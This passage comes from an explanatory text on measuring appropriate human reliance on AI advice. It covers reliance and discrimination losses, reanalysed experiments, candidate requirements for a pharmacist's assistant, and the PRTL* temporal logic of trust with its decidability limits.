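The user under-relies very slightly, which accounts for only about 4.5 of the 65 right answers that separate this user from the rational one. Poor discrimination accounts for the rest. If the display is the user's only clue, the figures imply that the user followed the advice in about 168 of the 220 high-confidence cases and 47 of the 130 low-confidence ones. The user therefore rejected advice they should have followed about 52 times and accepted advice they should have rejected about 47 times. These mistakes almost cancel out in the reliance level, which explains the contradiction at the start of this section.

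The reliance level is the same quantity as the switch fraction, so a requirement on it alone would be a poor check. A permitted range of 60% to 65% would admit both the user in the example and someone who read the display backwards, accepting all 130 pieces of low-confidence advice and only 90 of the 220 pieces of high-confidence advice. The second person's reliance level would be exactly right, at 62.9%, and their reliance loss would be zero. But only about 73% of their decisions would be correct, and their discrimination loss would be about 3.4.

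The appropriate level of reliance also depends on what the user can see. Without the confidence display, all 350 disagreements look alike, and the advice is right in 250 of them. A rational user would follow the advice every time, so the appropriate level would be 100%. A user who switched in 61.4% of disagreements would be under-relying heavily. The benchmark would equal the baseline, so the gain would be zero, and the two losses, which are divided by the gain, would be undefined.

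A confidence display helps only if people can use it sensibly. Most people would trust advice more when the AI shows higher confidence, but this may not be the best policy for someone who also has their own level of confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) defines a condition, called alignment, on how the AI's confidence relates to the user's. It proves that when alignment is perfect, at least one optimal policy places more trust in advice shown with higher confidence.

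### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with this advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the advice did not improve their accuracy further. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

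The reanalysis confirmed that participants took the advice more often than a rational user would have, but this caused very little of their loss. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, so participants needed help recognising which answers were wrong. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes would lower their reliance level without giving them that help.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a randomised trial in which 400 people answered LSAT questions and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each intervention reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but the interventions generally did not make reliance more appropriate. In some conditions, participants became more confident after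 relying on the AI inappropriately.

In another of the three experiments, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was much better at it than they were. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline because the participants' own answers added almost nothing to the AI's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to testing whether a team can beat its better member. They also found that telling people the AI's accuracy led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, while reliance loss was similar.

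In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted re-arrest. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Measured against each group's baseline and benchmark, however, those who predicted first did better overall, with less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. Asking for an initial prediction may therefore improve how often people follow advice without improving their choice of when to follow it.

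These results depend on an estimate of what a rational user could have achieved, which is hard to make when every case is different. Each hotel review appears in the data with one true label, and a calculation that treats the data as the whole truth assumes that the rational user knows that label. Bad luck then counts as a loss, which is the same flaw that outcome grading has. Guo and colleagues used this method for their main results and call it an upper bound. They then grouped similar cases, so that the rational user knew only how often each recommendation was right within a group. This gives a lower bound, and their conclusions stayed the same.

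### A known payoff

The calculation requires a payoff, and the example assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If accepting wrong advice is more harmful than rejecting right advice, the rational user should be more cautious, but in this example it takes a large difference to change the result. Following high-confidence advice gains 210 right answers and loses 10, so it remains better unless a wrong acceptance is more than 21 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Keeping the initial answer in low-confidence cases remains better unless a wrong rejection is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a wrong acceptance. Between these limits the appropriate level stays at 62.9%, so a developer doesn't need to settle the exact payoff. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general test, which checks whether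 one AI model offers more useful information than another across a whole family of payoffs.

A harder problem is that the user's payoff may differ from the developer's. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a user who can either accept the AI's answer or make the effort to solve the problem. They show that a rational user accepts when

AI's chance of being right ≥ user's chance of being right − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

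Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and the effort of solving the problem is equivalent to losing 4. Right and wrong answers differ by 20 points, so avoiding that effort is worth 4/20, or 20 percentage points of accuracy. A user who would be right 80% of the time therefore does equally well by accepting the answer of an AI that is right 60% of the time. A user who knows both figures and accepts the answer is making no mistake, but a check based on accuracy would classify the decision as over-reliance.

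Whether relying on an AI to save effort is over-reliance depends on whose interests count. For a film recommendation, the user's effort surely matters, but a patient would not want a doctor to save effort this way. Holstein and colleagues treat such reliance as a fault in the incentives. They tried to correct it in an experiment in which 180 people classified distorted images and could earn a bonus for right answers they worked out themselves. When the bonus applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence, over-reliance fell and performance improved. When it applied to every image, some participants gave up accuracy to pursue the bonus.

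### A known joint distribution

The rational user also knows how often the initial answer and the advice are right in each kind of case, and how often they are wrong together. Statisticians call this the joint distribution of the truth, the human's answer and the AI's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that real people rarely know anything so detailed.

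Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's opinion as independent of one's own when both draw on the same evidence. In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other has not given an opinion, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, it rises to 83.1%. But if the AI merely repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who neglects the correlation would think it was 83.1% and might start treatment.

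Amin and colleagues describe the benefit of advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it. When the penalty exceeds that value, people decide worse with an informative AI than they would alone. The reliance level is calculated only from cases where the person and the AI disagree, so it doesn't reflect the doctor's mistake here, where the two agree.

People can also make too little use of advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed judgements about whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%.

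Whether such people are relying inappropriately depends on whose information we judge them by, as it did for the students in the study by Jones and colleagues. A developer who has measured an assistant's accuracy at each confidence level can publish the figures, which makes it fairer to expect users to act on them.

Strategy grading still needs ground truth to measure those accuracies, but only for a sufficiently large sample of similar past cases. Once the developer knows that high-confidence advice was right in 210 of 220 disagreements, a program can grade a new decision without waiting to learn whether the advice was correct. The grades remain valid only while the assistant, the users and the questions stay much the same.

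### An independent initial answer

Guo and colleagues assume that users form their own answer before considering the advice. Otherwise, users may anchor on the advice or ignore it, and there is no separate human answer to compare with the advice. Most experiments meet this condition by asking users for an initial answer.

The two-step protocol removes the choice that Holstein and colleagues describe. Participants have already worked through the problem when the advice appears, so they can no longer save that effort by accepting the AI's answer. This is a second reason the protocol may understate reliance, at least for people who consult an assistant to avoid the work.

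The framework also limits the user to two options, their initial answer and the advice. This suits yes/no questions, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that when the answer is a number, people often settle on one that matches neither.

### Three candidate requirements

A developer could now write the requirement in several ways. Let *H* be the user's initial answer, *A* the advice, *F* the final answer and *Y* the ground truth. P(… | …) means "the probability of … given …".

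An outcome-graded requirement sets limits on how often the user accepts wrong advice and right advice:

P(F = A | H = Y, A ≠ Y) ≤ 0.10 and P(F = A | H ≠ Y, A = Y) ≥ 0.80

For yes/no questions, this is the requirement for the pharmacist's assistant. A user who always acted on the confidence display would just meet it, accepting 10% of the wrong advice and 84% of the right advice. But an outcome-graded limit can be stricter than the available information allows. If the developer tightened the first limit to 0.05, nobody using this display could meet both limits. The ten pieces of wrong advice shown with high confidence look exactly like the 210 right ones, so a user could avoid half of the wrong ones only by also rejecting half of the right ones, which would reduce the share of right advice accepted to 42%.

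A second possibility is to limit harm, meaning cases in which the user would have been right alone but is wrong with the assistant:

P(H = Y, F ≠ Y) ≤ 0.02

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) applies a limit of this kind to systems that give an expert a shortlist of answers. The method estimates the harm before anyone uses the system, from answers that experts gave alone, so it requires an assumption about how the same experts would have answered with a shortlist. One such assumption is that an expert who finds the right answer in a long list would also find it in a shorter list that still includes it. No experiment can verify this, because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision under both conditions with everything else unchanged. A weaker assumption about average success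 rates is testable, but it gives only upper and lower bounds on the harm. Recording an initial and a final answer avoids the need for these assumptions. The limit on harm doesn't detect under-reliance, because a user who never takes any advice always meets it.

A strategy-graded requirement needs one more symbol, *S*, for what the user can see when deciding, which here is the confidence display. Let *g*(*S*) be the advantage of the advice over the initial answer in disagreements of that kind:

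g(S) = P(A = Y | A ≠ H, S) − P(H = Y | A ≠ H, S)

In the example this is 200/220, or about 0.91, when confidence is high, and −50/130, or about −0.38, when it is low. The requirement is that users usually follow advice that has an advantage and usually reject advice that has a disadvantage:

P(F = A | A ≠ H, g(S) > 0) ≥ 0.90 and P(F = A | A ≠ H, g(S) < 0) ≤ 0.10

A user who only just met both limits would be right in 87.5% of decisions, more than the assistant alone. As written, the requirement treats an advantage of 0.01 the same as one of 0.91. A developer could replace the zeros with a margin, such as 0.1 and −0.1, to exclude near-ties.

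The three requirements give different verdicts on the same users:

| User | Accuracy | Outcome-graded | Limit on harm | Strategy-graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user in the example | 83.5% | fails | fails | fails |
| Always acts on the display | 90% | passes | passes | passes |
| Never takes advice | 70% | fails | passes | fails |
| Copies all advice, with the display | 85% | fails | fails | fails |
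| Copies all advice, without the display | 85% | fails | fails | passes |

The last two users behave identically. The one without the display passes the strategy-graded requirement because copying everything is the best policy for a user who can't tell good advice from bad. A developer could make this requirement easier to meet by removing the display, even though that would lower the best achievable accuracy from 90% to 85%. Also requiring a minimum accuracy, such as P(F = Y) ≥ 0.88, would prevent this.

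## Can a temporal logic express a user's trust in an assistant?

The three candidate requirements depend only on what users do, not on what they believe. Suppose two pharmacists accept the same wrong answer. The first finds it convincing, while the second doubts it but accepts it because customers are waiting. Both get the same result under each requirement, although accurate figures on the assistant's reliability might help the first pharmacist and would probably do little for the second.

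The temporal logics described so far can't distinguish these pharmacists, because their operators describe events and probabilities but not anyone's opinion of them. PRTL* adds operators for opinions. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced it for people who work alongside robots and driverless cars, and a fuller version appeared under the same title (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019). Neither paper discusses language models, so applying the logic to an assistant takes some interpretation.

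### The theory behind the operators

PRTL* formalises part of a psychological theory of trust from Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000). In this theory, trust is a set of beliefs that one party, the truster, holds about another, the trustee, in relation to something the truster wants done. The truster believes that the trustee can do it (competence) and will do it (disposition). The truster also believes either that they need the trustee (strong dependence) or that they are better off relying on the trustee than not (weak dependence).

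In this theory, the degree of trust is the truster's confidence that circumstances will allow success, multiplied by their confidence that the trustee is able and their confidence that the trustee is willing. If a user sees no outside obstacles, is 90% confident in an assistant's ability and 80% confident that it will use that ability, the degree of trust is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Swapping the two percentages also gives 0.72, but the user now doubts the assistant's ability more than its willingness, and would need different evidence to be reassured. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore object to treating trust as a single probability. They point out that someone may delegate a task in one case and refuse in another even though the overall chance of success is the same.

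PRTL* still expresses trust in numbers, but it calculates competence and disposition separately, which answers part of the objection. Earlier logics based on the theory had no probabilities.

### A game with hidden moves

A PRTL* model is built on a stochastic game, which has a set of agents, a set of states and a list of actions for each agent. Once every agent has chosen an action, a function gives the probability of each possible next state. Labels record which basic statements are true in each state.

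The running example in both papers is a game in which Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her $10 with Bob, he can turn the combined $15 into $40. He then either shares it, leaving each of them with $20, or keeps it all. If both care only about money, Bob will keep the $40, so Alice should not invest. But Huang and Kwiatkowska note that most human players do invest, and they attribute this to trust.

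To represent trust, the model gives each agent goals, which are general attitudes, and an intention, which is a commitment to one way of acting. An ordinary step in the game changes the world, for example when Alice hands over the money. A cognitive step changes only an agent's goals or intention, and the other agents can't see the result.

Alice invests with probability 0.9 if her goal is active and 0.3 if it is passive. Bob is either an investor, who wants a good long-term relationship, or an opportunist, who wants quick money. After Alice invests, Bob forms an intention to share or to keep, and acts on it.

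The model distinguishes legal intentions, which an agent could adopt, from possible intentions, which the agent might adopt given their goals and what has happened. Sharing and keeping are both legal intentions for Bob. But if he is an opportunist, his only possible intention is to keep, and if he is an investor, his only possible intention once Alice has invested is to share.

### From guesses to beliefs

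Alice and Bob have to guess each other's hidden goals and intentions. The model records these guesses in preference functions, which, despite the name, work as prior probabilities. Bob assigns probability 1/3 to Alice being passive and 2/3 to her being active.

As the game goes on, the belief function updates these guesses by Bayes' rule. It takes all the histories that fit what the agent has observed and divides the probability of each by their total:

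belief in a history = probability of that history / total probability of all histories that look the same to the agent

Before Alice acts, Bob therefore believes there is a 1/3 probability that she is passive. The probability that she is passive and invests is 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1, and the probability that she is active and invests is 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. If she invests, his belief that she is active rises from 2/3 to 0.6/0.7 = 6/7. If she withholds the money, it falls to 2/9.

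Alice guesses that Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. She thinks an investor would share with probability 3/4 and an opportunist never would. She learns nothing new about him by investing, so her belief that he is an investor stays at 1/2.

### Belief, competence and disposition

Let ψ (the Greek letter psi) stand for a statement about what will happen, such as "Bob's next action is to share". PRTL* has three basic operators for Alice's attitude to ψ:

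- B≥q(Alice: ψ) means that Alice believes ψ with probability at least *q*.
- CT≥q(Alice, Bob: ψ) means that Alice trusts Bob's competence to bring about ψ to degree *q* or more.
- DT≥q(Alice, Bob: ψ) means that Alice trusts Bob's disposition to bring about ψ to degree *q* or more.

Each operator compares *q* with an average over the histories that Alice can't tell apart, weighted by her belief in each. If *h* is a history and *i* is one of Bob's intentions, the averages are:

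belief = Σ belief in h × P(ψ | h)

competence trust = Σ belief in h × (highest P(ψ | h, i) over Bob's legal intentions)

disposition trust = Σ belief in h × (lowest P(ψ | h, i) over Bob's possible intentions)

These simpler definitions apply when each intention determines how an agent will act. The full definitions also cover agents who choose their actions strategically.

Replacing "at least" with "at most" swaps the highest and lowest values, so CT≥1 and CT≤0 can both be true. In the money game, both are true of Bob's sharing, because he can either make it certain or rule it out. A developer who wants to say that a user's competence trust is below 0.9 should therefore write "not CT≥0.9" rather than "CT<0.9".

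The ordinary temporal operators also apply to trust. The formula P≥1(◇ DT≥0.7(Alice, Bob: ψ)) means that, with probability 1, Alice's disposition trust in Bob will eventually reach 0.7. Opinions can also be about other opinions. For example, B≥0.7(Bob: DT≥0.5(Alice, Bob: ψ)) means that Bob believes, to degree at least 0.7, that Alice's disposition trust in him is at least 0.5.

### Three numbers for the same Bob

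Alice has invested and wonders whether Bob will share. She considers two histories, one for each kind of Bob:

| Bob's hidden goal | Alice's belief | Chance of sharing under his best legal intention | Chance of sharing under his worst possible intention | Chance of sharing by Alice's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted average** | | **1** (competence trust) | **1/2** (disposition trust) | **3/8** (belief) |

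(The working in the 2019 paper attaches the 1 and the 0 for disposition trust to the wrong histories, but this leaves the average unchanged.)

Competence trust is 1 because either kind of Bob could share if he chose to. Disposition trust is 1/2 because only an investor would choose to, and Alice thinks there is an even chance that Bob is one. Belief is lower still because Alice thinks investors share three times out of four, when in this game they always share after an investment. If her guess were accurate, her belief would also be 1/2.

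The operators for competence and disposition trust cover the intentions Bob could form next. The belief operator, however, is defined on the assumption that nobody changes their mind from now on, so Huang and colleagues calculate Alice's belief after Bob has formed his intention but before he acts.

The choice of number can change whether Alice should invest. She ends up with $20 if she invests and Bob shares, nothing if she invests and he doesn't, and $10 if she withholds. If the chance of sharing is 3/8, investing is worth $7.50 on average, so she should withhold. At 1/2 it is worth $10, the same as withholding, and at 1 it is worth $20.

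If they played again with the same goals, Alice's trust would depend heavily on whether Bob had shared the first time. If he had, she would be certain that he was an investor, because she thinks opportunists never share, and her disposition trust would rise to 1. If he had kept the money, her belief that he was an investor would fall to (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2) = 1/5, and her disposition trust would also fall.

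### A doubt about disposition trust

Disposition trust is supposed to describe Alice's attitude, but Huang and colleagues define it using Bob's real intentions, which she can't see. They acknowledge that it would perhaps be more natural to use her guesses about his intentions.

Suppose Bob changes so that, as an investor, he would keep the money too, and Alice doesn't notice. Her guesses stay the same, but the definition now gives her a disposition trust of 0. A measure of her attitude shouldn't change because of something she hasn't seen. The definition also makes part of the calibration that Lee and See describe automatic, since Alice can be wrong about Bob's goal but never about what an investor would do.

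The alternative definition would weight each of Bob's intentions by the probability that Alice gives it. In the example, this yields 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8, the same as her belief, so the revised operator would add nothing. Huang and colleagues keep the original definition partly because the alternative would make formulas about one agent's opinion of another's opinion very complicated. For example, calculating what Bob believes about Alice's trust would require his estimate of the probabilities she gives to his intentions.

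Disposition trust also ignores how likely each intention is, because it uses only the worst possible one. An investor who shared 99% of the time and kept the money 1% of the time would count the same as one who never shared. The paper recommends building models in which each agent has only one possible intention at a time, or very few. That is easy in a small game, but much harder for a system whose behaviour varies from one reply to the next.

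### How trust turns into reliance

So far the operators describe only attitudes. A guard function connects them to action by attaching a condition to each intention, and the agent adopts the intention when the condition is true. Bob's guards are as follows:

| Bob's goal | He intends to share if | He intends to keep if |
|---|---|---|
| investor | B>0.7(Bob: Alice is active) | that condition is false |
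| opportunist | never | always |

Before Alice invests, Bob's belief that she is active is 2/3, just below the threshold. Her investment raises it to 6/7, so an investor now shares. The modeller doesn't have to write down what Bob does after every history, because it follows from his beliefs. This is particularly useful when the game is repeated. However, no algorithm can check every PRTL* formula on every model.

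Alice's decision to invest is an act of reliance, and Huang and Kwiatkowska suggest that she invest only if DT≥0.7(Alice, Bob: Bob shares) holds. She would withhold her money at a disposition trust of 1/2, but would invest after good experiences with Bob.

For a user and an assistant, a guard might be:

follow the advice if B≥0.8(User: the advice is right)

Someone who follows wrong advice under this rule may have had too high a belief, or too low a threshold for a decision of that importance. Castelfranchi and Falcone draw the same distinction between two kinds of over-confidence. One person trusts the trustee more than the trustee deserves, and the other judges the trustee correctly but accepts too much risk. The convinced pharmacist made the first mistake and the hurried one made the second. A model with guards can distinguish these mistakes, which a record of the pharmacists' answers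 can't.

Guards may depend on goals as well as beliefs, so they can also represent reliance without trust. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, most students followed an assistant that they later rated poorly. A model that required every user to pass a belief threshold could not explain this behaviour, but a user whose goal is to finish quickly could have a guard that is always true, like the opportunist's guard for keeping the money. Because guards can fit almost any behaviour after the fact, a developer needs independent evidence for the ones they choose.

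A guard can return a degree of belief rather than only true or false, and the model then gives each intention a probability proportional to its guard's value. On a question with several options, a user might believe with probability 0.6 that the advice is right and with probability 0.2 that their own answer is. In the model, this user follows the advice 75% of the time. A rational user would follow it every time, so proportional guards build some misplaced reliance into the model.

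### A pharmacist and an assistant

Suppose an assistant can answer a question about drug interactions by searching the handbook, which gives the right answer 95% of the time, or from memory, which gives it 70% of the time. The developer has set some copies of the assistant to be thorough, and these always search. Others are set to be quick and never search, although they could. The pharmacist can't see the setting and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is "thorough". The pharmacist also thinks, wrongly, that a thorough assistant searches only 80% of the time. Treating the setting as the assistant's goal and the method as its intention gives:

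competence trust = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.95

disposition trust = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85

belief = 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70) + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.82

Competence trust is what the pharmacist thinks the assistant could achieve at its best. Belief is how often the pharmacist expects the advice to be right. A thorough assistant is actually right 95% of the time and a quick one 70%, so the pharmacist trusts the thorough one too little and the quick one too much. If the threshold for following advice is 80%, the pharmacist follows the advice of both.

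The user's half of the model is fairly natural, since users do have goals, such as accuracy or speed, and decide whether to follow advice. The main idealisation is that the user remembers every observation and updates by Bayes' rule, which, as Amin and colleagues stress, requires more knowledge than real people have.

The assistant's half is harder to justify because it attributes intentions to a language model. Huang and colleagues describe an intention as a committed plan, but in the mathematics it is only a label for a way of choosing actions, so the calculation above doesn't require the assistant to want anything. The theory of trust doesn't require this either, since Castelfranchi and Falcone expect goals and beliefs only of the truster, and in *Trust* (2020) they apply the notion to instruments and technologies. On this reading, "disposition" means only how the assistant tends to behave.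 It is still useful to distinguish disposition from competence, because an assistant may be able to find the right answer but often agree with a user's mistake.

Deciding what to count as an intention is harder, and the trust values depend on it. A modeller could treat every possible reply from a language model as a separate intention. Competence trust would then be 1 for any question that has an answer, because one of the possible replies is right. But disposition trust, which considers only the worst case, would usually be 0, because the model usually has at least a small chance of giving a wrong reply. An excellent assistant and a terrible one would therefore get the same two values.

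Grouping replies into a few methods, such as searching and answering from memory, avoids this result. But the developer chooses the grouping, and a different grouping can change the numbers. Suppose the thorough assistant skips the search once in a thousand questions. Disposition trust falls from 0.85 to 0.70 if the developer lists this lapse as a separate possible intention, but barely changes if the developer treats it as part of a single method called "usually search". The assistant's behaviour and the pharmacist's opinion are the same in both models.

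Belief is therefore the safest of the three operators for this purpose. It depends on the user's guesses about the assistant, which are hard to measure, but a rare lapse in the assistant's behaviour affects it only slightly.

### Needing the assistant and being better off with it

In the 2019 version, strong dependence, ST≥q, is true when exactly one of B≥q and CT≥q is true. Competence trust can't be lower than belief as long as the trustee's current intention is a legal one, so strong dependence then means that the truster's belief is below *q* but their competence trust is at least *q*. The pharmacist depends strongly on the assistant for an accuracy of 90%, since belief is 0.82 and competence trust is 0.95. The pharmacist doesn't expect the advice to be that accurate but thinks it could be if the assistant always searched.

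The 2017 version uses disposition trust instead of competence trust. Under that definition, the pharmacist does not depend strongly on the assistant for 90% accuracy, because disposition trust is only 0.85. A developer who uses this operator has to say which version they mean.

Weak dependence, WT, looks more promising, because "better off relying than not" is nearly the condition that Fok and Weld set for strategy-graded reliance. In the 2019 version, it compares two averages over the histories that the truster can't tell apart:

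Σ belief in h × (chance of success that the truster expects, given their guesses about the trustee's intentions)

Σ belief in h × (highest chance of success over the truster's own legal intentions)

WT> is true if the first average is higher than the second.

This formula doesn't work for a user who is deciding whether to follow advice. The second average uses the user's best option in each history separately, as if the user knew which history was the real one. Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on a yes/no question, and the user thinks the advice is right with probability 0.7. The best option is to follow the advice in the history where it is right and to keep the initial answer in the history where it is wrong. The user then succeeds in both histories, so the second average is 1. The first average can never exceed 1, so weak dependence would be false however good the assistant was.

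The 2017 version compares disposition trust with the chance of success if nobody changes their intention. That avoids the problem of the all-knowing user, but both sides of the comparison still hold the user's intention fixed, even though the user is choosing whether to follow the advice.

For yes/no questions, a simpler formula does the job. When the user and the assistant disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the user thinks it better to follow the advice if

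B>0.5(User: the advice is right)

If the question has more than two options, the advice and the user's initial answer may both be wrong, so the formula has to compare the user's belief in each. PRTL*'s belief operator can compare a belief only with a fixed number. A developer can get around this by listing thresholds and requiring that the belief in the advice reach at least one that the belief in the initial answer doesn't. With thresholds at every percentage point, the formula would miss only differences of less than one point.

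### Writing down overtrust

All of these formulas describe what a user thinks. A formula for excessive trust also needs a standard to compare the user's opinion with. Huang and Kwiatkowska take this standard from outside the model. An agency has rated Bob as trustworthy to degree *q*, based on his investment record, and the model checker tests whether Alice's disposition trust is higher than *q*. For an assistant, the rating could be its measured accuracy. But a single rating covers every question, so it doesn't reflect differences in accuracy between common and rare drugs.

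The model can also supply the standard itself, through the ordinary probability operator P:

B≥0.9(User: the advice is right) and not P≥0.9(the advice is right)

This formula calculates P from the actual history, including the parts that the user can't see. Once the assistant has given its advice, that history determines whether the advice is right, so the probability that it is right is either 1 or 0. The formula therefore counts any confidence in advice that turns out to be wrong as overtrust, which again means grading the user by the outcome. In the confidence display example, a user who was 95% confident in all the high-confidence advice would be nearly perfectly calibrated, but the formula would still count ten cases of overtrust.

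One way to write a strategy-graded version is to add a third agent to the model, the Observer. The Observer takes no actions and sees exactly what the user sees, but its guesses about the assistant match the measured frequencies. It plays the same part as the rational user in Guo and colleagues' framework. Overtrust then becomes:

B≥0.9(User: the advice is right) and not B≥0.9(Observer: the advice is right)

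For high-confidence advice, the Observer's belief is 210/220, or about 95%, so a confident user passes in all 220 cases. For low-confidence advice, the belief is 40/130, or about 31%, so a user who is 90% sure of it trusts the advice too much, even when the advice is right.

The Observer also settles what "likely correct" means in the developer's original sentence. For yes/no questions on which the user and the assistant disagree, and if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the two clauses become:

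□(disagree and relies → B>0.5(Observer: the advice is right))

□(disagree and B>0.5(Observer: the advice is right) → relies)

In plain English, this means that whenever the two disagree, the user relies on the advice if and only if a well-informed person looking at the same screen would think it more likely right than wrong. As before, a developer would replace "always" with limits on how often each clause may fail.

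These two clauses use the belief operator, but not for the user's own beliefs. The user's trust matters in the guards, where it helps predict whether a particular kind of user will meet the requirement and, if not, whether the cause is a mistaken belief or a low threshold.

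## Can a computer verify such formulas, and where does the model of the user come from?

With the Observer's help, PRTL* can express the developer's sentence, that the user relies on the assistant only when it is likely correct. A shorter version would drop the Observer and use the user's own belief:

□(relies → B≥q(User: the advice is right))

In words, whenever the user relies on the advice, the user believes with probability at least *q* that it is right. (Huang and colleagues give no formulas about advice, so this one adapts their operators to a new purpose.)

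This formula is too easy to satisfy because it checks only whether users believe the advice they follow, and those beliefs may be unfounded. A pharmacist who is 95% sure of a wrong answer and follows it passes at *q* = 0.9. Any user whose guard is "follow the advice if B≥0.9" also passes, however bad the assistant is, because the formula only repeats the guard. The hurried pharmacist, who follows advice without believing it, fails even when the advice is right.

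A version with weak dependence, in which users rely on the assistant only if they are better off doing so, has the same weakness. Even if a developer repaired the definition to suit a user choosing between two answers, it would still compare two averages taken from the user's beliefs, so a user who wrongly thinks the assistant is the better judge would satisfy it.

The ordinary probability operator, P, has the opposite fault, because using it means grading the user by the outcome. Huang and colleagues prove that B and P always agree for an agent who can see the complete state of the system, so using B with an all-seeing Observer would be no improvement on P.

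The Observer, whose expectations are accurate, is useful only if the user's expectations can differ from them, and some differences are awkward to represent in PRTL*. Agents in a model may disagree about each other's goals and intentions, but they all use the same probabilities for everything else. The pharmacist can be wrong about how often the assistant searches the handbook, but not about how often a search gives the right answer. To represent a user who overestimates the accuracy of a search, the modeller has to treat accuracy as a hidden goal. For instance, some copies of the assistant could be "accurate" and others "inaccurate", with the user and the Observer disagreeing about the proportion of each.

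### Why no algorithm can check every model

The verification procedure in the 2019 paper has three steps. The first computes from the guards which intentions each agent could form after each history. The second updates the agents' expectations of each other to match, and the third checks the formula on the resulting model. Huang and colleagues prove that the first and third steps are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every model and formula.

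Both proofs rely on an older result about probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton is a machine that reads a string of letters and has finitely many states, some of which are "accepting". Each letter moves it at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. The emptiness problem is to decide whether any string leaves the machine in an accepting state with probability at least ε, and no algorithm can do this for every machine.

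Huang and colleagues turn such a machine into a PRTL* model with a single agent, who sees each letter but never the state. After any string, the agent's belief that the machine is in an accepting state equals the probability that the string has put it there. Now consider this formula, in which ∃ means "in at least one possible course of events":

∃◇ B≥ε(Agent: the machine is in an accepting state)

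The formula is true exactly when a suitable string exists. An algorithm that could check every PRTL* formula would therefore solve the emptiness problem, which no algorithm can do.

This model has no trust operators and no changes of intention, so belief alone causes the difficulty. Even if a model has only a few states, the agent's belief is a number that can keep taking new values as long as the agent keeps observing.

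Checking the Observer's first clause requires the same kind of search. For yes/no questions, the clause fails if, in some course of events, the user relies on the advice when the Observer thinks it is at least 50% likely to be wrong. An algorithm has to determine whether this can happen in any history, however long.

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every model, but many individual models are easy to check. In the confidence display example, if each question is independent of the last, the Observer's belief about disputed advice is always about 95% or 31%, so there are only two cases to examine. Checking becomes difficult when the Observer can keep learning about the assistant over an unlimited number of questions.

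### Three fragments that a computer can check

Huang and colleagues identify three restricted versions of the problem, called fragments, that algorithms can solve. The table gives the computational complexity of each. A "polynomial time" algorithm is usually practical for large models. Every known algorithm for a "PSPACE-hard" problem can take exponential time in the worst case. A "PSPACE-complete" problem is a PSPACE-hard problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory.

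| Fragment | Cost | Main restrictions | What the reliance requirement loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (BPRTL*) | PSPACE-hard, solvable in exponential time | no "always" or open-ended "eventually" | any guarantee beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Long-run (PRTL₁*) | PSPACE-complete | no guards, one agent's beliefs, no beliefs inside P | the link from trust to reliance, limits on error rates, an Observer who learns gradually |
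| Qualitative (PQRTL₁*) | polynomial time | no guards, one pattern of formula, certainty only | the word "likely" |

The bounded fragment keeps the guards, so it can still be used to predict what a user will do from what the user believes. It has no "always" operator, but Huang and colleagues say it can be extended with operators that have a time limit, so a developer could require both clauses to hold for the next ten steps. The algorithm attaches to each state a record of everything the agents have observed. With ten possible observations at each step, there would be 100,000 possible records after five steps and 10 billion after ten. Each question takes several steps, including asking it, receiving the advice and deciding what to do, so ten steps might cover three questions, but a pharmacist may ask hundreds before settling into a habit.

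The long-run fragment allows "always" again, and the Observer's two clauses fit it because they involve only one agent's beliefs. A limit on how often a clause may fail doesn't fit, because it would put a belief inside the probability operator. Without guards, the model also can't derive reliance from trust, so the developer would have to enter the user's behaviour directly, for example that the user follows 76% of disputed high-confidence advice.

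This fragment also requires that whether a belief passes its threshold depend only on which states the agent considers possible, not on how probable each one is. The confidence display meets this condition because screens showing "high" and "low" leave different states possible. An Observer who slowly learns whether a copy of the assistant is thorough or quick does not meet it, because both kinds may remain possible throughout while one becomes more probable than the other.

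The qualitative fragment covers only formulas such as:

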